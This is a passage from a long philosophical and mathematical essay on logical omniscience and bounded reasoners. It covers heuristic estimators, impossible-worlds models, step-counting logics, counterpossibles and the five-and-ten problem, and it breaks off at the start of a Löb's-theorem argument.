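- **Respect for proofs.** Anyone with a proof that $X \geq 0$ can turn it into an argument that keeps the estimate of $X$ from being negative, whatever other arguments the program receives.
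- **Irrelevance.** An argument that has no bearing on $X$ leaves the estimate unchanged.
- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments makes no difference.
- **Presumption of independence.** Unless the arguments give a reason to think that $X$ and $Y$ are related, the estimate of $XY$ is the product of the two estimates.

The first two properties already require an estimate of 4 for $2 + 2$ with no arguments, though they don't settle $2 \times 2$. Supplying a refutation of "2 + 2 = 5" as an argument should bring the probability of that statement to 0 immediately, whereas a logical inductor may take any finite time. For the $10^{100}$th digit of pi, a natural default is a probability of one in ten for each value. These probabilities would stay the same because nobody can supply the calculation.

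In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. The simplest candidate applies the presumption of independence at every step of a calculation. When they tried it on a small logical circuit with three random inputs, it gave a probability of 30/64 that the output is 1. The true probability is 1/4, and the estimate is wrong because two of the intermediate results depend on the same input.

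A more sophisticated candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks how intermediate quantities vary together. For two quantities, it tracks their covariance, which is the average of their product when both average 0. If no argument gives the covariance of a pair, the method presumes it is 0. The method has all the properties except respect for proofs.

The following example shows why it fails. Suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each average 0 and their squares each average 1. Someone has calculated that $X$ and $Y$ have a covariance of 0.9, and so do $Y$ and $Z$, but nobody has calculated the covariance of $X$ and $Z$. With a default of 0, the method's estimate is

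$$\widetilde{\mathbb{E}}\left[(X - 2Y + Z)^2\right] = 1 + 4 + 1 - 4(0.9) - 4(0.9) + 2(0) = -1.2$$

The estimate must be wrong, because a square cannot have a negative average. The error comes from the default, which ignores that two quantities that both follow $Y$ closely must also follow each other. A default of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ gives a sensible estimate of 0.42. But the problem recurs with relations among larger groups of quantities, and Christiano and colleagues know of no fix for those cases that avoids exponential running time. They also reject replacing negative estimates with 0, because doing so would discard information and could violate linearity.

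Valid arguments can also mislead. Suppose that $X$ is the sum of many terms, each either 1 or −1. Someone who calculates only the positive terms and submits the results can push the estimate of $X$ far too high without saying anything false. For some infinite sums, a person could keep pushing the estimate up or down forever. Having two opponents take turns doesn't solve this, because arguments for one side may be more efficient than arguments for the other. Proofs are safer in this respect, since a valid proof establishes its conclusion no matter who chose it.

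### Errors that nobody could have predicted

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes the further requirement that a heuristic estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper's example is the sum $Y$ of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \dots, \sqrt{120}$. Before any digits are calculated, each of the twenty has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 90. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. The second is 4, which lowers it back to 90. Once all twenty digits have been calculated, the estimate is 78, the correct answer.

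Before anyone calculates the first digit, the estimate of what the next estimate will be should also be 90. If it were 91, the present estimate should already have been 91. Let $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$ be the estimate of $Y$ given the set of arguments $\Pi$, and let $\Pi'$ be a subset of $\Pi$. The requirement is then

$$\mathbb{G}\bigl(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\bigr) = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

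This copies the law of iterated expectations from ordinary probability theory. A companion requirement, error orthogonality, is roughly that the program's estimates of other quantities should not help predict the error either.

However, a program might satisfy the equation merely by recognising questions about its own later estimates and repeating its present estimate. The equation is also little help in designing an estimator, because even its simplest instances involve the program's own code.

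Christiano and colleagues therefore try a test that doesn't rely on the program's output about itself. Over a specified distribution of problems, the program's errors should average zero and be uncorrelated with certain simple predictors. They call this accuracy, and they show that it is hard to achieve when combining arguments. In their first example, the answer is a sum of exponentially many terms, and each argument adds up some of them. Combining two arguments by linear regression requires knowing how much they overlap. They prove that computing the overlap is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle. They conjecture that no other method of combining the arguments is both efficient and exactly accurate. Their algorithm uses random sampling to combine the arguments with approximate accuracy, but it can become very slow if the arguments are nearly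 redundant.

Their second example is the permanent, which for a matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ is $ad + bc$. For large matrices it is infeasible to compute. The presumption of independence gives three different estimates, depending on whether one applies it to rows, columns or the whole matrix:

$$R = \frac{(a+b)(c+d)}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{(a+c)(b+d)}{2}, \qquad M = \frac{(a+b+c+d)^2}{8}$$

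If the entries are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the accurate linear combination is $R + C - M + \tfrac{1}{2}$. For the matrix with rows $(20, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, whose permanent is 21, this combination gives $21 + 21 - 66.1 + 0.5$, or about −23.6, even though every entry is positive. Multiplying $R$ by $C$ and dividing by $M$ gives 6.7, which is too low but positive. However, estimates combined by multiplication in this way fail the test of accuracy. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is probably the wrong way to make their principle precise, and leave open whether there is a right one.

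### A result for random neural networks

Much of this work comes from the Alignment Research Center, which hopes to use such estimates to find rare but serious failures in neural networks. If a failure occurs once in a trillion inputs, running the network on a million random inputs will almost certainly miss it, but an estimate based on the network's structure might detect it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) studies untrained multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. It reports theoretical and experimental evidence that a method using no samples can estimate their expected loss much more efficiently than random sampling. The paper also cites a broad 2025 conjecture by Neyman and colleagues that such "mechanistic" estimates can match or beat any other estimation procedure.

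The result supports the conjecture in one favourable case. An untrained network has random weights, so it has little hidden structure that would violate the presumption of independence. Training adds structure, and an estimator for trained networks would need arguments that describe that structure.

### Arguments or a track record

Gauss found by counting primes in large tables that about one in $\ln n$ numbers near $n$ is prime, as Asvin G. recounts. Christiano and colleagues derive the same rule by treating divisibility by each smaller prime as an independent event, which gives a reason for the rule that counting does not. They call Gauss's kind of reasoning inductive and the derivation deductive.

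Inductive and deductive estimators also treat checked cases differently. Suppose someone samples 1,000 terms of a sum with $2^{256}$ terms, and every one is a 7. An inductive reasoner would conclude that the other terms are probably 7s too. A purely deductive estimator corrects its estimates for those 1,000 terms but not for the others. Similarly, checking that an even number satisfies Goldbach's conjecture removes one possible counterexample from the deductive calculation but doesn't change the estimates for larger numbers.

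Arguments can justify an estimate the first time a question comes up. For example, SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles data into 256-bit strings. Whether any 256-bit input produces a string of zeros is decidable, but searching through all the inputs is infeasible. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, the probability that one does is about $1 - 1/e$, or 63%. Logical induction would have to learn from experience that arguments of this kind predict well before accepting this one.

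A track record is better at revealing a problem that nobody has identified. The failed search for solutions in cubes was a warning even to someone who hadn't found the formula connecting them. If twin primes stopped appearing at the expected rate, a sensible person would eventually stop betting on them, despite the independence argument. Christiano and colleagues agree, but suspect that some overlooked argument would then explain the change. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed a similar principle, that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason.

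The consistency of strong axiom systems may be an exception. There are infinitely many proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If each had some independent chance of ending in a contradiction, ZFC would almost certainly be inconsistent, but few mathematicians believe it is. Christiano and colleagues describe some ways an estimator might overturn this conclusion, but think it is too early to tell whether any of them works.

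Neither approach alone is enough for someone deciding how much to bet on Goldbach's conjecture. The independence argument makes a chance counterexample almost impossible, but the bettor's main risk is that everyone has overlooked something, as with the cubes, so she would want to know how often mathematicians have had to reverse such arguments. Christiano and colleagues looked at Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three-quarters of the conjectures. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because it is hard to rule out bias without a formal definition of a good argument. The figure also isn't the rate she needs, because the problems are still unsolved and nobody yet knows how many of the arguments reach the right conclusion.

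## Whether a principled line separates obvious from hidden falsehoods

Refuting a wrong digit of pi takes the same kinds of easy steps as refuting "2 + 2 = 5", but far more of them. Anyone who holds that a sensible agent must know that the sum is wrong, but need not know that the digit is, has to say how many steps are too many or find some other difference between the two.

David Lewis admitted that he could not draw a principled line between subtle and blatant impossibilities. Bjerring's *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* quotes a letter in which Lewis told the logician Graham Priest that he often reasoned about subtly impossible situations, but gave up suppositions that led to blatant impossibilities. Lewis wrote that this distinction was "just what I don't understand".

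### A chain of easy steps

Suppose that a conclusion follows from some premises by a long proof. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, point out that no agent can then meet all three of these conditions:

1. She believes the premises.
2. She believes every trivial consequence of what she believes.
3. She does not believe the conclusion.

Suppose an agent believes every trivial consequence of her beliefs, where a consequence is trivial if she can reach it with at most $n$ uses of her rules of inference. Then, as in Elga and Rayo's argument about credences, each line of a proof from her beliefs follows trivially from what she already believes, so she ends up believing the conclusion. Choosing a small $n$ doesn't help, because the argument works even for $n = 1$.

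An agent who accepts the axioms of Peano arithmetic and never misses an easy deductive step knows every digit of pi. But if she can miss easy steps, she might miss one of the eight steps in the refutation of "2 + 2 = 5".

Some logicians have tried to weaken the agent's logic instead. Rasmussen discusses systems by Levesque and others in which "not $A$" can be true or false independently of $A$. An agent in such a system may know $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$" without knowing $B$. But she still knows every conjunction of things she knows, including conjunctions too long to read. Bjerring and Skipper add that a theorem-proving program may use classical logic throughout and run out of time, so it would be wrong to call it omniscient in some weaker logic.

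Every bounded agent therefore fails the second condition somewhere. The dispute is over which easy consequences she can miss without being incompetent.

### Bjerring's impossibility result

Bjerring proves that if each impossible world is complete, one cannot solve the problem by letting the agent consider worlds with hidden contradictions and excluding the worlds with obvious ones.

He first needs a definition of "obvious". The length of a sentence is a poor guide, since a sentence that repeats one claim ten times and then denies it is long but plainly false, while the negation of Goldbach's conjecture is short and not plainly false. He therefore counts inferences. A set of sentences is blatantly inconsistent if one can derive a contradiction from it with at most one use of a rule. A world is a set of sentences, and the theorem is that no collection of worlds satisfies all of the following:

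- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- None of the worlds is partial. For every sentence $A$, each world contains either $A$ or "not $A$".
- None of the worlds is blatantly impossible, which means that none contains a blatant inconsistency.

The proof uses a language whose only connectives are "not" and "if ... then", since these suffice to define the others. Suppose a world treats both connectives normally, so that it contains "not $A$" exactly when it lacks $A$, and contains "if $A$ then $B$" exactly when it lacks $A$ or contains $B$. The world is then consistent, because all its sentences are true together if one counts the basic sentences it contains as true and all other basic sentences as false.

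An impossible world must therefore break one of the two rules. If it breaks the rule for "not", it contains some sentence together with its negation, because it is not partial. If it breaks the rule for "if ... then", it contains one of these sets:

$$\{A,\ A \to B,\ \neg B\} \qquad \{\neg(A \to B),\ \neg A\} \qquad \{\neg(A \to B),\ B\}$$

The first set leads to a contradiction by one use of modus ponens, which derives $B$ from $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$". The other two each lead to a contradiction by one use of the rule that "not (if $A$ then $B$)" implies both $A$ and "not $B$". So every complete impossible world is blatantly impossible.

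Bjerring proves this only for propositional logic and sets "2 + 2 = 5" aside, but he expects similar results for stronger logics. To see why, suppose the axioms of PA are true in a complete world but 43 × 37 is 1592. Every line of the calculation that leads to 1591 is either true or false in that world. Since the axioms are true and the result is false, there must be a first false line, which follows in one step from true ones. For instance, 86 + 20 might be 106 in this world while 86 + 21 is 108.

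This result is surprising, but it doesn't follow that the agent could easily recognise such a world as impossible. Someone who reads the two lines about 86 side by side will see the mistake at once, but she has to find them first. In a world with a wrong digit of pi, the only mistake might be somewhere in a calculation of more than $10^{100}$ lines. Bjerring assumes that a competent agent always rules out a world that contains a blatant inconsistency, which is questionable when the world contains infinitely many other sentences.

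Idealists and Stalnaker reject the first of the three conditions, since they use only possible worlds.

Bjerring thinks the most promising option is to give up the second condition and allow partial worlds, but he warns that they can't be too partial. A world that contains only "$A$ and $B$" leaves open whether $A$ is true, and even whether "if $A$ then $A$" is true, though a competent agent would see at once that both are. The ten descriptions of arithmetic that pass Halpern and Pucella's test are also partial, since each gives a value for the digit of pi without the calculation. This lets them exclude "2 + 2 = 5" without excluding any value for the digit, but they also leave out most easy sums. If one kept adding every easy consequence to each description, nine of the ten would end in contradiction. Partial worlds can therefore exclude all the obvious falsehoods, but they must leave out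 some obvious truths.

Bjerring and Skipper later gave up the third condition, as they also do in their model of credences.

### Whether the line is vague

Jago accepts that every bounded agent misses some trivial consequence of what she knows. In *The Impossible* (2014), he calls such a failure an epistemic oversight. He argues that it is never determinate that an agent has any particular oversight, so we can never properly accuse her of a specific one.

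Jago compares the problem to a colour version of the ancient paradox of the heap. A row of colour samples runs from red to orange, and no two neighbours look different. Some red sample must be followed by one that isn't red, but nobody can say which. Likewise, an agent may know the premises of a long proof but not its conclusion. There must be a step where her knowledge stops, but according to Jago, any attempt to identify that step is bound to fail.

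The word "obvious" is plausibly vague. A falsehood that takes eight steps to refute is obvious and one that takes $10^{100}$ steps is not, but few people would defend an exact number of steps as the boundary. A vague distinction can still be a good one, like the distinction between red and orange. Both "2 + 2 = 5" and a false claim about a distant digit of pi are far from the boundary.

One of Bjerring and Skipper's objections concerns a simple machine that stores $p_1$, "if $p_1$ then $p_2$", "if $p_2$ then $p_3$" and so on, and can use modus ponens only once. The only consequence trivial for it is $p_2$, so we know exactly which oversight it must have. They also argue that the comparison with colours assumes what it should support, because a long proof resembles the row of colour samples only if we already accept that nobody could find the step where knowledge ends.

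Another objection is that vagueness doesn't explain how people behave. If we ask a competent person about each trivial consequence of her beliefs in turn, she will answer "yes" every time. This looks like good evidence that she believed all of them, although she must have failed to believe at least one. Jago could reply that each question changes what she believes. That seems true, but then her ability to reason explains her answers, rather than vagueness.

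The machine is a convincing counterexample to the claim that oversights are never determinate. Human oversights may still usually be indeterminate, because nobody designed people to stop after a fixed number of steps.

### Counting steps

Duc, in *Reasoning about Rational, but not Logically Omniscient Agents*, argued in 1997 that the standard rules of epistemic logic are wrong about when an agent knows a conclusion. Most logicians had responded to omniscience by weakening the logic until the agent knew less. Duc objected that no real agent always thinks in the pattern of one weak logic, and that logics weak enough to be realistic tell us almost nothing about her. He proposed instead that an agent who knows the premises of a valid rule will know the conclusion "if she thinks hard enough". With $\langle F \rangle$ for "after some course of thought", his rule for modus ponens is

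$$KA \wedge K(A \to B) \to \langle F \rangle KB$$

In Duc's system, an agent who knows "$A$ and $B$" may not yet know $A$, but she can come to know both $A$ and any theorem of propositional logic. Duc has to assume that she forgets nothing while she thinks, because otherwise she might forget a premise before using it.

This describes an agent who can reason but isn't omniscient, but it doesn't distinguish short courses of thought from long ones. If we added the axioms of arithmetic to the system, the agent could learn the digit of pi after some course of thought, just as she could learn that 2 + 2 is not 5. Rasmussen therefore replaces $\langle F \rangle$ with a separate operator for each inference rule and specifies how long each rule takes to apply. Suppose an agent knows "not not $A$" and "if $A$ then $B$". To reach "$A$ and $B$", she removes the double negation, uses modus ponens and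 joins the results. If these steps take one, two and one seconds, she needs four seconds.

Bjerring and Skipper add worlds to this approach and count steps instead of seconds. They prove that if an agent can come to believe the premises of an inference after $m_1, \dots, m_k$ steps, and the conclusion follows from the premises in $n$ steps, then she can come to believe the conclusion after

$$m_1 + \dots + m_k + n$$

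steps. The total explains why being able to take every easy step doesn't make her omniscient. Each line of a proof may be one step from the last, but the distance from what she believes now keeps growing. If someone asks whether 2 + 2 is 5, the question prompts her to work it out, and she can say "no" almost immediately even if she had no belief about it before.

Suppose that an agent has a budget of 1,000 uses of the axioms of PA. Multiplication has two axioms:

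$$x \times 0 = 0 \qquad\qquad x \times Sy = (x \times y) + x$$

To work out 43 × 37, she uses the right-hand axiom 37 times and the left-hand one once, which turns the product into 37 additions of 43. Each addition takes 44 uses of the addition axioms, so she reaches 1591 after

$$38 + 37 \times 44 = 1{,}666$$

uses. Refuting "43 × 37 = 1592" takes 1,592 more, as she removes one $S$ at a time from both sides and is left with $0 = S0$. The total is 3,258. She can refute "2 + 2 = 5" with 992 uses to spare, but her budget runs out before she has even finished the multiplication.

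A schoolchild, however, would easily refute "43 × 37 = 1592". She knows her tables and works with decimal digits, so long multiplication takes her only four single-digit products and some adding. She could do it faster by noticing that 3 × 7 ends in 1, so the answer can't end in 2. The table compares the two methods.

| False statement | Uses of the axioms of PA | Single-digit products in long multiplication |
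|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 = 5 | 8 | None |
| 2 × 2 = 5 | 14 | 1 |
| 43 × 37 = 1592 | 3,258 | 4 |
| A wrong product of two 32-digit numbers | More than $10^{62}$ | 1,024 |

The number of steps therefore depends on the agent's rules and notation, and on whether she notices a shortcut, as well as on the falsehood itself. Bjerring and Skipper deliberately let the modeller choose both the rules and $n$.

An agent limited to 1,000 single-digit products could multiply 31-digit numbers but not 32-digit ones. Solaki (2021), in *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, objects to fixed limits like this because it is unclear what could make $n$ steps feasible and $n + 1$ too many. In her models, the agent starts with a certain capacity for each resource, such as time and memory. Each rule uses a set amount of each resource, and the agent can apply the rule only if enough is left.

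Solaki's example involves two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Alice knows that any card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The first card shows an A and the second a 7. She begins with 5 units of time and 4 of memory. For the first card she uses modus ponens, which takes 1 unit of time and 2 of memory, and learns that the number on its back is even. For the second she uses modus tollens, the inference from "if $A$ then $B$" and "not $B$" to "not $A$". This takes 3 units of time and 2 of memory, and she learns that the letter on its back is not a vowel. She has 1 unit of time left and no memory, so she must stop.

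Reasoning in this model also removes worlds. At first Alice considers a world where the second card has a vowel on its back, although the rule and the 7 exclude this. Modus tollens would produce an explicit contradiction in that world, so the world is removed. This could not happen in Skipper and Bjerring's model of credences.

Unlike a bare number, Solaki's approach gives a reason for stopping. Its boundary is still sharp, but no sharper than the one between having enough money for a ticket and being a penny short. Its treatment of memory is less realistic, since a person can write down a result and free her memory for the next step. A limit on the steps someone can take immediately has a related problem, because a teacher could ask about a proof one line at a time and the student would get a fresh set of steps for each question. With enough time and paper, she could go far beyond any limit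 on a single answer, though she would never have enough of either to reach the $10^{100}$th digit.

### Measuring the computation

In *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, Zeynep Soysal (2023) defines belief partly by what the agent can compute. Roughly, someone believes a statement if she can easily compute that it is true, so that she can make her actions depend on it. On this definition, an adult who has never thought about 17 + 5 already believes that it is not 23, whereas on Bjerring and Skipper's account she may only be able to come to believe it.

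Soysal's definition has the advantage of crediting people with the easy knowledge they rely on all day. It also avoids the chain argument. Suppose $B$ follows from $A$ in one step, but computing $A$ already takes the most work that counts as easy. The agent then believes $A$ but not $B$. An agent in this model can therefore miss an easy step only at the end of a long computation. Which beliefs the model attributes to an agent then depends on how much computation counts as easy.

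Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for theories of knowledge rather than a limit for any particular agent. A theory passes if, for every statement of the form "the agent knows $F$" that it counts as valid, $F$ has a proof whose size is at most some fixed polynomial in the size of that statement. Under a theory that fails, agents have knowledge that they could obtain only through unreasonably long proofs.

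Standard epistemic logic fails the test because it attributes knowledge of every logical truth and, on assumptions that most complexity theorists accept, some short logical truths have no short proofs. Artemov and Kuznets contrast it with justification logic, where a knowledge claim has to include a reason. Justification logic replaces "she knows $F$" with "$t$ is her reason for $F$", where $t$ records the steps of the derivation. A long derivation makes the claim long too, so the theory passes. In arithmetic, the agent's reason for "2 + 2 is not 5" is easy to write out, while a reason for the digit of pi that recorded the whole calculation would be far too long to write. This is a good answer to the chain argument, because every extra step makes $t$ longer. But the test classifies theories, and doesn't establish how long a $t$ a given person can be expected to produce.

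Aaronson's case for polynomial time draws on axioms for feasible computation that Alan Cobham proposed in the 1960s. The axioms are roughly that a few basic operations are feasible, that doing one feasible computation after another is feasible, and that repeating a feasible operation once for each digit of the input is feasible as long as the results don't grow too long. Cobham showed that the functions built this way are exactly those computable in polynomial time.

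Adding an easy computation to a polynomial-time one keeps the total within polynomial time, whereas adding steps to a computation can push it past any fixed limit on their number. If one computation takes time $n^2$ and a second takes the square of that, the total is about $n^4$, which is still polynomial. Yet not everything computable can be computed in polynomial time. This removes part of the apparent paradox about the chain of easy steps, because adding a fixed number of them is harmless, and trouble arises only when the number added grows too fast with the size of the question.

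The objection is that polynomial time classifies infinite families of questions by how fast the work grows, while a bettor faces a single question of a fixed size. Taken alone, the question about the $10^{100}$th digit of pi is trivial for a program that just prints the right answer, though nobody knows which program that is. How the question's family is classified also depends on notation. If we write the position in decimal, it takes 101 digits, and the known methods need time exponential in the number of digits. If we write it as a row of $10^{100}$ strokes, the same methods run in time polynomial in the number of strokes. And although multiplication takes only polynomial time, nobody can multiply two numbers of a trillion digits by hand.

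Polynomial time is thus a better measure of general abilities, such as knowing how to multiply, than of particular beliefs. To decide whether someone ought to reject a given falsehood by this evening, we need to know how many steps that takes and how fast she works.

### What would count as evidence

In an experiment by Sandra Marcus and Lance Rips (1979), which Solaki cites, people judged in 98% of cases that the conclusion of modus ponens followed, and these answers took about 1.9 seconds. For modus tollens, they did so in 52% of cases, taking about 2.9 seconds. Counting every rule as one step is therefore an inaccurate measure of how hard inferences are for people.

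Psychologists disagree about what makes modus tollens harder than modus ponens. Rips holds that the mind has a built-in rule for modus ponens but has to construct an indirect proof for modus tollens. Philip Johnson-Laird thinks that people imagine situations, or models, that fit the premises, and that they need to check one model for modus ponens but three for modus tollens. Problems with short proofs but many models, or the reverse, could test whether proof length or the number of models better predicts mistakes and delays.

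Other findings count against any measure based on logical form alone. In Peter Wason's selection task, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to check whether every card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is A and 7. In the early versions, fewer than one person in ten got it right, although it takes only modus ponens and modus tollens. People did much better when the rule was that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18, even though the problem has the same form. Counting steps or measuring proof size would predict that the two versions are equally difficult.

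Extra information can also make an easy inference harder. Suppose people read that a student will study late in the library if she has an essay to write, and that she has one. They conclude that she will study late. Many no longer conclude this when they also read that she will study late if the library stays open. Bjerring and Skipper assume in their model that additional premises never block an inference. This is true in classical logic, but these readers may reasonably take the new sentence as a hint that the library could be closed.

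Such evidence can show which inferences people find easy, but not directly which ones they may be excused for missing. Most people failed Wason's original task, and their answers were still wrong. Solaki argues that standards of rationality should be ones that bounded reasoners can meet. The drinking version suggests that many people who fail with letters and numbers can make the same inference in better conditions. A person's performance in good conditions therefore seems a fairer standard than her average performance. By that standard, an adult who accepted "2 + 2 = 5" because she was tired would still have made an avoidable mistake. Familiar wording or an extra hour would not help anyone find the $10^{100}$th digit of pi.

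## Reasoning from a false supposition and deciding when to stop computing

A bettor with a good excuse for not knowing the $10^{100}$th digit of pi may still want to consider what would follow if it were a 7. She also has to decide whether to buy a ticket on the digit. Nine of the ten suppositions she could make about its value are necessarily false. Theories of bounded agents differ on whether she may leave such a supposition open, what she may infer from it, and how it should affect her choices.

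### Everything follows from 2 + 2 = 5

In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. Logicians call this explosion. From "2 + 2 = 5" it takes four lines:

1. 2 + 2 = 5. (This is the supposition.)
2. 2 + 2 = 5, or London is in France. ("$A$ or $B$" follows from $A$.)
3. 2 + 2 ≠ 5. (This is a theorem of PA.)
4. London is in France. (By line 2 at least one of the two claims is true, and by line 3 it isn't the sum.)

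The same steps would prove that London is not in France.

Mathematicians nevertheless often reason from false suppositions. To prove that there is no largest prime, suppose that there is one, $p$, and let $p!$ be the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $p$. No number from 2 to $p$ divides $p! + 1$, because each leaves a remainder of 1. So $p! + 1$ has no prime factor up to $p$, and by the supposition there are no larger primes. It must therefore be prime itself. But it is larger than $p$, so it can't be prime, and this contradiction refutes the supposition.

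A mathematician who has reached the contradiction could go on to derive that London is in France, but she has no reason to. She wanted the contradiction so that she could reject the supposition, and once she rejects it she no longer relies on anything she derived from it.

Explosion does no harm to the bettor either. To derive that London is in France from "The $10^{100}$th digit of pi is a 7", she would also need the premise that the digit is not a 7, which she doesn't have. Any short derivation of 0 = 1 from the supposition would also be a short refutation of it, so if the refutation is out of her reach, explosion is too. She can still infer that if the digit is a 7, it is odd and her ticket pays. She can use classical logic throughout, provided that she has to derive each conclusion step by step.

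This leaves the falsehoods that people have already refuted, which they also reason about.

### If 5 + 7 were 13

Suppose that someone asks you what 5 + 7 is, and you answer 11. Now consider two sentences:

- If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum right.
- If 5 + 7 were 13, I would have got that sum wrong.

Most people would call the first false and the second true. Both are counterpossibles, conditionals that say what would be the case if something impossible were true. *Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French and colleagues, 2017) takes the example from the philosopher Daniel Nolan and defends the common judgment.

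On David Lewis's account, "If $A$ were the case, $B$ would be" is true if $B$ is true at all the possible worlds that are most like ours among those where $A$ is true. There are no possible worlds where 5 + 7 is 13, so any sentence of the form "If 5 + 7 were 13, $B$ would be the case" is true. *The counterpossibles of science* compares this to a claim about all unicorns, which logicians count as true because there are no unicorns.

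Timothy Williamson, the best-known recent defender of this view, replies that the example fails when one thinks it through. If 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and subtracting 1 eleven more times would make 0 equal to 1. You gave 0 right answers, so you would have given 1 and got the sum right after all.

Berto and colleagues answer that a conditional's truth depends on which facts the speaker holds fixed. To conclude that you would have been wrong, we need only hold fixed that the question was about 5 + 7, that you said 11 and that 11 is not 13. Williamson's argument also relies on the usual facts about subtracting 1. But supposing that 5 + 7 is 13 already changes the structure of addition, so it seems arbitrary to insist on keeping all the rest of it.

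Nolan's best-known example draws a conclusion about people from a mathematical impossibility. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes believed that he had squared the circle, which is impossible. Nolan asks whether sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared if Hobbes had secretly done it. It seems plainly false that they would have, since they would not have known.

Williamson explains such judgements as the result of applying a useful habit where it doesn't work. *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* gives two examples that seem incompatible, "If whales were fish, their behaviour would differ from what it actually is" and "If whales were fish, their behaviour would be just as it actually is". When a supposition is possible, we are right to reject one such conditional after accepting its opposite, and Williamson thinks we keep doing so when the supposition is impossible.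 According to *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?* (2026), this would matter for philosophy generally because the false results of a mental shortcut feel just as intuitive as the true ones.

The explanation doesn't cover every case. "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" seems false, and so does "If it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday". As Berto and colleagues point out, a habit of rejecting one conditional after accepting the other can't lead anyone to reject both.

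Williamson has a stronger argument from mathematics. The proof that there is no largest prime can be presented by saying that if there were a largest prime $p$, then $p! + 1$ would be prime, and that it would also not be prime. Both conditionals have to be true for the proof to work. But if impossible suppositions can change arithmetic, it is unclear why we should trust the usual facts about division. Berto and colleagues reply that people doing a proof hold those facts fixed, while people discussing whether there are only finitely many numbers do not. In such a discussion, it would be right to say that if there were a greatest number, there would be a greatest prime.

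*Counterpossibles in Science* (McCloone, Grützner and Stuart, 2022) also sets out an argument from science, due to Jenny and Tan. Scientists seem to treat some counterpossibles as true and others as false. If scientific reasoning is a model of good reasoning, then Lewis's account is mistaken about both how people reason and how they should.

Berto and his co-authors give the better account of ordinary judgements, but it depends heavily on what is held fixed. Their formal model lets an impossible world contain any set of sentences, so the modeller has to choose what to hold fixed, as in impossible-worlds models of knowledge.

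The dispute makes only a limited difference to the bettor. Williamson agrees that people can suppose impossible things and reason from them, and if she supposes that the digit is a 7, she will conclude that her ticket pays long before she meets a contradiction. But she can't choose by asking which conditionals are true on Lewis's account. If the digit is not a 7, that account makes both "If the digit were a 7, my ticket would pay" and "If the digit were a 7, my ticket would pay nothing" true.

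### Conditioning on a sentence that PA refutes

Probability theory has the same difficulty in another form, because the probability of $B$ given $A$ is calculated by dividing by $\Pr(A)$. A coherent agent assigns probability 0 to a wrong digit, so conditioning on it gives 0/0, which is undefined. Karl Popper's alternative axioms take conditional probability as basic and so allow some conditions with probability 0, but under these axioms every sentence has probability 1 given a contradiction.

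The bettor doesn't have this problem, because her credences are incoherent. She gives a credence of 0.1 both to "The digit is a 7" and to "The digit is a 7 and my ticket pays", so her credence that the ticket pays given that the digit is a 7 is 1.

Logical inductors handle conditions in a similar way. Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ on day $n$ as

$$P_n(\varphi \mid \psi) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi)}{P_n(\psi)} & \text{if } P_n(\varphi \wedge \psi) < P_n(\psi) \\[1ex] 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

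They prove that the resulting prices satisfy the logical induction criterion for PA with $\psi$ as an extra axiom. This guarantee is valuable if $\psi$ is consistent with PA. If PA refutes $\psi$, the result guarantees nothing about the prices, because no world remains plausible once the refutation has been found, so no trader can exploit any prices.

Suppose a share in $\psi$ costs 10 cents and a share in "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" costs 5 cents, so the price of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ is 50 cents. A trader who thinks this is too low can buy one share in "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" and sell half a share in $\psi$, for a net cost of zero. If $\psi$ is true, the trader gains 50 cents when $\varphi$ is true and loses 50 cents when $\varphi$ is false. If PA refutes $\psi$, all the shares are worthless, so the trader gains nothing by correcting a silly conditional price, and whoever made it silly loses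 nothing. If the prices of $\psi$ and "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" both reach 0, the definition gives every sentence a conditional price of 1, which is explosion again.

This is a serious problem when a bet's condition never comes true, as with "The agent takes this option" for an agent that always refuses the option. It matters little for a long sequence of digits, because about one in ten is a 7 and bets that depend on a 7 regularly pay out.

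### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a simple program that gets this wrong. It knows its own code and the code of its surroundings, which simply pay out whatever it takes. It spends a fixed amount of time looking for a proof of a sentence of this form, where $x$ and $y$ are 0, 5 or 10:

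> If the agent takes the $5, it gets $x$ dollars, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $y$ dollars.

If the agent finds a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

The argument uses Löb's theorem, which is also why two FairBots cooperate. In Levine's notation, $\Box P$ is the arithmetical sentence expressing that $P$ has a proof in PA. The theorem states that if PA proves "$\Box P \to P$", then PA proves $P$. Let $P$ be the sentence "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0".

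1. Suppose that $P$ has a proof.
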